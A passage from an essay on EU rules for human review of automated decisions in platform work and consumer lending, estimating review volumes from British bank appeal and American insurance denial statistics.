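|---|---|---|
| Suspension, closure of an account or equal harm | Have a human take the decision | Always |
| Other decisions that software takes or supports, such as allocating jobs | Explain them and review them on request | When the worker asks |
| The effects of the systems as a whole | Evaluate them at least every two years, involving workers' representatives | Not necessarily |

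Uber's argument that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief would not have helped it much if these rules had applied between 2018 and 2022. The length of a suspension matters under Article 22 of the GDPR because that article requires a significant effect, whereas Article 10(5) of these rules explicitly names suspensions. If a platform's software blocks a driver on a Friday evening and staff first look at the case on Monday, the software has taken the decision, even if staff then restore the account immediately.

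Even when the law requires a person to decide, that person may only click "confirm". The directive reduces this risk by requiring platforms to employ enough oversight staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this work. Staff in the Polish job centres expected to have to explain every correction to the ministry and had no comparable protection. The directive does not specify how long a person must spend on a suspension, so courts will probably have to develop a test much like the GDPR's test for meaningful involvement.

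Workers also have a more precise right to review than borrowers do. A worker who asks for a review must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. For serious decisions such as a suspension, she must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if she doesn't ask for them. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted a year earlier, sets no deadline for a review and allows software to refuse credit if the GDPR permits it.

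Cost may explain some of this difference. A ride-hailing platform allocates jobs constantly but closes relatively few accounts. A handful of employees could thoroughly review the 126 deactivations for low ratings that Uber reported for 2021, while a lender that refuses 30 percent of its applicants would need staff to review a large part of its ordinary business. But a courier who loses her account may lose her whole income, and that is a better reason than cost to treat her differently from someone refused credit for shoes. The reason is weaker when the applicant needed the loan for a car to get to work.

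A platform could try to avoid the extra work by leaving a driver's account open while its software offers her fewer rides. Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles influenced the rides drivers were offered. The equal-harm wording covers such a decision if the driver loses about as much as she would from a suspension. To rely on it, she has to show that the software caused the loss, but a month with few customers would look much the same to her.

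## How much human review these rights produce

Review on request adds little human work, because few people ask for it. In two schemes with published figures, one for British firms refused by their bank and one for American health insurance claims, between 0.3 and 3 percent of refusals led to an appeal. Even a modest review band, in which staff check doubtful applications, gives a lender many times more files to review than appeals do. Lenders seem to keep the band mainly because these checks are profitable, and they would probably keep most of it without Article 22 or the revised Consumer Credit Directive.

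### A formula for the review share

The review share depends on the share of applications in the review band (*b*), the share that software refuses (*d*) and the request rate (*q*).

**Review share = b + d × q**

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year. Employees examine the 10 percent that fall in its review band, or 10,000. Its software refuses another 30 percent, or 30,000, and 2 percent of those applicants ask for a review, which adds 600. Employees examine 10,600 applications in all.

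The lender then buys a better scoring model and eliminates the band. If the software refuses half of the applications that used to go to a person, it now refuses 35,000 people, and 2 percent of them, or 700 people, request human review. Human review has fallen by 93 percent, although the applicants have the same rights as before.

If the law required a person to examine every refusal, the same lender would need far more staff. The table is based on 20 minutes per file and a 7.5-hour working day.

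| Design | Files reviewed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Band, with other reviews on request | 10,600 | 471 |
| No band, reviews only on request | 700 | 31 |
| Band, and a person for every refusal | 40,000 | 1,778 |
| No band, but a person for every refusal | 35,000 | 1,556 |

At 220 working days a year, the original system needs about two full-time employees. Reviewing only on request takes one employee about six weeks, and reviewing every refusal takes eight employees all year.

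Requests alone would restore the old volume only if 10,600 of the 35,000 refused applicants, about 30 percent, asked for human review. In general, the request rate that makes up for a lost band is (b + d × q) ÷ (d + r × b), where *r* is the share of the band's cases that the software goes on to refuse. The 30 percent figure assumes that *r* is one half, but other values change it little. The rate would be 35 percent if the software approved everyone in the old band and 26.5 percent if it refused them all.

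The lender's choice of cutoffs also affects the total more than the applicants' behaviour does. In the original system, raising the request rate by one percentage point adds 300 reviews, while widening the band by one point adds about 1,000.

The formula leaves out requests from people whose application an employee has already read. Under the directive, they can also request a review. If 2 percent of the 5,000 people refused in the band did so, the lender would have 100 more reviews, but no additional applicant would have their case read by an employee. The formula also leaves out borrowers who contest an approval because the loan is too small, so its figure is too low for a lender that makes many reduced offers.

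### Appeals by small firms in Britain

The GDPR does not require firms to publish how many people ask for human intervention, and the directive's right is only weeks old. The closest substitute is a British scheme for small firms that recorded refusals, appeals and results. In 2011 the largest banks agreed to let businesses with a turnover of up to £25 million appeal if they were refused credit. The scheme was voluntary, as the Treasury confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Bank Services* (2016). Professor Russel Griggs monitored it as independent external reviewer.

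Griggs explained the procedure in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). A firm could appeal for any reason, including feeling that the decision was unfair. The appeal went to a different lender at the same bank, usually a more senior one. Nine times out of ten, this lender asked for more information before deciding. This kind of review would probably count as meaningful human involvement, since the reviewer had authority, experience and new facts.

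RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013) gives figures for the year to March 2013. The banks received 735,000 credit applications and refused 14 percent of them, or 102,900. Firms appealed against 3,311 refusals, a request rate of 3.2 percent. The banks reversed 1,297 of these, a reversal rate of 39 percent. At this request rate and without a band, the invented lender would carry out about 1,130 reviews, roughly a tenth of its original volume.

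*Leave to appeal* (Griggs, 2013) defines a reversal as an agreement that satisfies both sides, even if it is not the loan the firm first asked for. A reversal therefore did not always mean that the bank had been wrong. According to RBS, the final arrangement was very different from the request in most of these cases. For example, it would count as a reversal if a firm asked for an overdraft of £20,000 and accepted £8,000 against security.

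Results also varied widely between banks. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2014), the MP Sir Andrew Stunell said that one large bank had refused about 50,000 loan applications in 2013. Of those firms, 1,063 (about 2 percent) appealed and 117 won, a reversal rate of 11 percent. He had written to five banks. One other sent some information, and three replied only that they followed the agreed process. The bank's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions were good or that its reviewers were reluctant to change them, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

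British firms and consumers probably request reviews at different rates because the amounts of money and effort involved differ. By June 2014, more than 9,000 appeals by firms had produced nearly £42 million of lending, with a reversal rate of 36 percent. That is about £13,000 for each successful appeal, enough to justify an afternoon of paperwork. A shopper has much less reason to dispute a decision about €180. But writing a short message to a pay-later company takes less effort than preparing new accounts for a bank.

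Many of the firms had also dealt with a person before the refusal. Griggs told the committee that banks generally used credit scoring for loans under £25,000, while larger loans involved more judgment. The 3.2 percent therefore covers refusals by both software and staff. People refused by software may be keener to reach a human, but nobody at the bank will have mentioned an appeal to them.

### Denied insurance claims in the United States

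American health insurers issue far more denials than British banks do, and customers appeal against an even smaller proportion of them. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, analyses plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed against at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3 percent. Insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials and reversed the rest.

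| Scheme | Request rate | Reversal rate | Reviews for the invented lender without a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| British banks, year to March 2013 | 3.2% | 39% | About 1,130 |
| One British bank, 2013 | About 2% | 11% | About 700 |
| American insurers, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | About 110 |

The insurance figure is probably too low to use for lending. It counts claims, and one patient may have a dozen in a year. The treatment has already taken place, so some patients may see the denial as a matter between the insurer and the hospital. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, which a clinic can often resolve by sending the claim again. KFF does not report how many denials software made alone.

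Surveying people gives a higher appeal rate than counting claims. In KFF's 2023 survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance said they filed a formal appeal. The survey covered problems of every kind, so 10 percent isn't the share of denials that people appeal either. Even at that rate, the invented lender without a band would carry out 3,500 reviews, a third as many as its employees did before.

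The American figures also show that few people who lose an appeal to their insurer go further. They can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer, but among insurers that reported at least ten such cases, customers did so after only 4 percent of unsuccessful appeals. A refused borrower who doubts the lender's review can complain to a data protection authority or sue, but the American experience suggests that hardly any will.

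### Who does not ask

The request rate cannot exceed the share of refused people who know that they can ask. In the first quarter of 2013, 13 percent of small British firms knew about the appeals process, and a year later 12 percent did.

In March 2019, interviewers for the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019) asked 27,524 Europeans whether they had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, such as a loan decision by an algorithm. Forty-one percent said they had heard of it, and 8 percent said they had used it. The 8 percent figure is hard to believe, since it would mean that tens of millions of people had used the right within ten months of the GDPR taking effect. Some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary complaint to a bank. The figure also cannot serve as a request rate, because it covers the whole population and not just people refused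 by software.

If 41 percent of the hypothetical lender's refused applicants knew of the right, about three quarters of those who knew would have to use it to restore the old volume of human review.

The directive should raise awareness, because a lender has to mention the right to human assessment when it refuses someone. The British figures allow an optimistic estimate of the effect this could have. If 13 percent of the refused firms knew about appeals and 3.2 percent appealed, about a quarter of those who knew did so. If every refused consumer knew about the right and used it at the same rate, the invented lender without a band would receive about 8,700 requests, not far short of its original 10,600 reviews.

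I doubt that notices will have anything like this effect. The 13 percent is for small firms in general, most of which had no reason to find out about appeals. Firms that had just been refused a loan were probably better informed. If half of them knew, only about one in sixteen of those who knew appealed. People who are told about a right may also forget it. RBS wrote to about a million business customers to explain how to appeal, and general awareness stayed low. American insurers must explain the right to appeal when they deny a claim, and the appeal rate is still under 1 percent.

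Awareness can also fall again. In the surveys of Irish small firms in *Q2 2025 Bank Watch Report* (2026) by ISME, a small-business association, the share that knew about banks' appeals procedures fell from 68 percent at the end of 2023 to 41 percent in the second quarter of 2025. The figures vary considerably between surveys, so the fall may be partly chance.

Some applicants know they can ask for a review but have good reasons not to, so the fact that they don't ask doesn't show whether the software was right. Stunell described a firm in his constituency that needed a short-term loan and did not appeal, because the money would have been of no use by the time the bank answered. The directive sets no deadline for a review, so a consumer who needs a loan because their car has broken down may make the same choice. Others go to another lender or accept that they cannot afford the loan.

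A past refusal can also stop someone from applying again. *Back to borrowing?* (2014), a British study of firms that wanted credit but did not ask for it, included in-depth interviews with 25 of them and traced their discouragement to an earlier refusal. Firms that knew about the appeals process were less discouraged because a first rejection no longer seemed final. The formula does not count people who are put off applying, because it covers only applicants who are refused. A right to review may benefit them even if they never use it.

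Griggs sampled refusals from several banks and concluded that between 2 and 5 percent of firms that had not appealed had a case for reconsideration. At Stunell's bank, that would be roughly 1,000 to 2,500 firms, though Stunell mistakenly told the House 10,000 to 25,000. The minister replied that such a low percentage did not suggest a significant problem. Stunell answered that even 2 percent would double the number of appeals at that bank.

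The earlier national figures give some support to both. If Griggs's range also held for the year to March 2013, another 2,000 to 5,000 firms had a case, compared with the 1,297 that won on appeal, so review on request missed more deserving firms than it helped. But to find them, the banks would have had to reread nearly 100,000 files, or 20 to 50 for each deserving firm. Among the firms that appealed, the reviewer found one deserving firm in every two or three files. People who ask for a review tend to know what went wrong, so reviewers find errors in their cases more often than they would in other people's, and the success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the rest.

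People who understand their finances less well may lose most under such a system. In *SME remedies*, Griggs (2016) wrote that he often saw banks refuse small firms because they had not supplied correct information at first, and later change their minds. Owners of very small firms gave varying answers to questions about revenue and profit, and did not always separate business from personal costs. Someone who fills in the form wrongly may not realise that this caused the refusal, and so has no obvious reason to complain. An explanation that names the main variables would help, but the directive requires one only if the applicant asks.

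### When appeals lead to routine review

A small number of requests can change how a lender treats other applicants. Firms had made almost 19,500 appeals by March 2017, according to the trade publication MPA's report on Griggs's sixth annual review. The reversal rate had fallen from 39.5 percent in the first year to 28.7 percent in the latest. Griggs attributed much of the fall to the banks' own "refer" processes, in which they looked at a proposal again before refusing it. In effect, the banks had begun to do routinely some of the reviews they had previously done only on request.

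Griggs told the Treasury Committee that a bank is paying for the same work twice if it reverses 70 percent of its refusals on appeal. Such a bank does better to find the missing information before it refuses.

For the invented lender, this effect could easily add more reviews than the requests themselves. Suppose employees handling the 600 requests keep reversing refusals just below the lower cutoff. The lender lowers that cutoff, so that 2 percent of all applications move from automatic refusal into the band. Employees then review 12,000 applications in the band and 560 on request. That is 1,960 more reviews than before, over three times the number of requests that prompted the change.

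The evidence for this effect is limited. MPA does not report how many applications the banks referred, and the reversal rate did not fall steadily. City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* put it at 20.8 percent in the first nine months of the 2014–15 financial year, compared with 28.7 percent two years later. A lower rate may also mean that more firms with weak cases had started to appeal. Griggs had seen the banks' files and his explanation is plausible, but he was also describing the success of a scheme he oversaw.

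Lenders can learn from appeals without adding people to the process. Griggs described a woman with a sound business whose bank had refused her a loan because she had dropped off the electoral register when she moved in with her boyfriend. She registered again and got the loan. A bank that sees several such cases could have an employee check them, or it could add a question about recent moves to the online form and have the software process the answers. Griggs said the main change at two banks where refusals had fallen substantially was that they gathered more information at the start.

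The British banks also had a reviewer, Griggs, who published results, compared banks and asked why their reversal rates were high. Neither Article 22 nor Article 18 provides for such a reviewer, and a European lender can leave its reversal rate unexamined. A high rate creates some extra work and loses the lender some business, but without comparable figures from competitors it may not notice that anything is wrong.

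### What automation rates can show

If the law were the main reason for human review in lending, automation should have slowed or reversed when the GDPR took effect in 2018, or after the SCHUFA ruling in December 2023. No published series of automation rates for European consumer lending appears to exist, so this cannot be checked directly. The available evidence at least shows that automation continued after both events. In 2019, a German trade journal described automated decisions as standard in retail lending.

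The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, talked to 13 of them about AI between May and August 2025 (*AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. AI mostly supported decisions by people, but the banks often automated small retail loans entirely. People were more involved in decisions on larger or riskier applications and on complex products.

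This pattern makes sense for a bank that weighs the cost of review against the money at stake, but it fits Article 22 less well, because refusing a small online loan can also be a significant decision. The ECB also found that banks disagreed about what a "human in the loop" is. Some took it to mean only that someone could explain a credit decision to a customer who asked. The banks described their own practice, and the ECB did not assess whether it was lawful.

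Borrowers in the United States have no general right to human review of credit decisions, but lenders have not automated all of them. In PYMNTS's *The State of Digital Lending Readiness* (2024), a trade survey that appears to cover the United States, 70 percent of financial institutions had mostly or fully automated their consumer lending, while the other 30 percent still relied on people for a good part of it. Only 33 percent had mostly or fully automated small-business lending, where approvals need more verification. These are shares of institutions, so they don't show how many applications reach a person. The review bands in the FDIC's manual and MeridianLink's example are also American examples of human review.

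American law focuses on telling people why a lender refused them. Guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, as PYMNTS summarised it, told lenders to give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm had made the decision. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of her spending could not cite only "purchasing history" and had to name the behaviour that counted against her. She can use this to correct an error or apply elsewhere, but the lender does not have to have an employee reconsider the decision.

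The American comparison shows that review bands can exist without a law like Article 22. But the American and European markets also differ in credit data, loan sizes and other rules, so the comparison cannot show how wide the European bands would be without Article 22.

### Profit, fraud and the law

Lenders keep a review band where reviews earn more than they cost. Suppose a review costs €30, and each sound loan that would otherwise have been refused earns €200 after expected losses. Review is then profitable if more than 15 percent of the reviewed files become sound loans. In a band of doubtful cases the share might be 25 percent, so each review would earn €50 on average. The banks in iff's survey thought that 6.6 percent of their refusals were unjustified. At that rate, reviewing every refusal would earn about €13 a file, less than half the cost.

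Griggs told the Treasury Committee that some banks had compared loans granted on appeal with their other loans, and that at most of them the two groups defaulted equally often. This suggests that the reviews had identified borrowers whom the first decision had misjudged. Jesse Norman, a member of the committee, asked what value the banks' original selection had added if the firms they refused did just as well as those they accepted. The comparison doesn't show that the original selection added no value, because it covered only firms that a senior lender had picked out from those that appealed.

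In German credit lending, human reviewers supply knowledge that the software lacks. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes risk analysts who decide the cases in the review band. An adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. A caseworker understood that their income had fallen only temporarily and told him to process the application manually. Most of the systems HIIG found follow fixed rules, which are poorly suited to temporary drops in income.

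Front-desk staff, however, had no authority over clear results, so an applicant whom the software had refused could talk to a branch employee without reaching anyone able to change the decision. This matches the calculation above, in which banks pay for judgment only where it is likely to change a profitable decision.

Fraud is a separate reason for human review. The banks in the ECB's workshops used AI to raise alerts in real time, and specialist investigators followed them up. All of the banks kept people involved in fraud detection, either to make the final decision or to handle matters such as customer complaints afterwards. They also reported that better models raised fewer false alarms, which means that fewer innocent customers come under suspicion and investigators have fewer files to review. Banks would still do this work without Article 22, because a bank that ignores an alert may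 lose the whole loan.

Banking supervision adds further requirements. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) are in force and set standards for how banks grant and monitor loans. According to the authority's *Explanatory note on guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, they clarify the use of automated models in credit decisions and set specific governance requirements for them. As the Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* summarises these requirements, a bank should document a model's method, assumptions and data, have a way to detect and prevent bias, and check the quality of the model's input data. It should also document how it uses the results and monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of the whole portfolio.

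These duties create work for model specialists and risk managers, but they concern the model and the portfolio. A bank can discover that its automated loans default too often without checking whether it wrongly refused a particular applicant. Lenders also pressed for lighter treatment of small loans during the consultation, and the EBA's table of responses records objections that many of the proposed requirements did not suit small, short-term consumer credit. Respondents also raised the use of scorecards and other automatic models for small loans, and the EBA amended the text.

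How much review the law itself adds depends on how much a lender fears the consequences of breaking it. In the example, reviewing a refusal outside the band costs €30 and earns €13, a loss of €17. A lender with 30,000 such refusals a year would lose about €500,000 by reviewing them all. If it cared only about money, it would review them only if it expected to lose more than that in fines and claims over automated refusals. Both German fines over unexplained credit card refusals were below €500,000. A fine as large as Uber's would change the calculation, but a lender has to multiply it by the chance of being fined, and it can argue that the contract exception covers its refusals.

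For a lender that takes this risk, the law adds only the reviews that people request, and profit and fraud still determine the width of the band. A lender that doubts it can rely on the contract exception may review every refusal, which in the example means 40,000 files instead of 10,600. The law therefore probably affects lenders unevenly, and an average automation rate could hide the differences.

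Britain may soon provide a better test of whether prohibiting automated decisions leads to more human review. Since February 2026, British lenders have no longer needed a special exception to let software refuse an ordinary loan, while EU lenders still do. If British lenders cut back their human review of clear refusals and comparable EU lenders do not, the old prohibition had been causing some of that review. If both groups cut back at the same rate, better models and the cost of staff are the likelier explanation. The comparison would need the share of applications that people review at each lender before and after the change, with separate figures for doubtful cases, fraud alerts and reviews on request.
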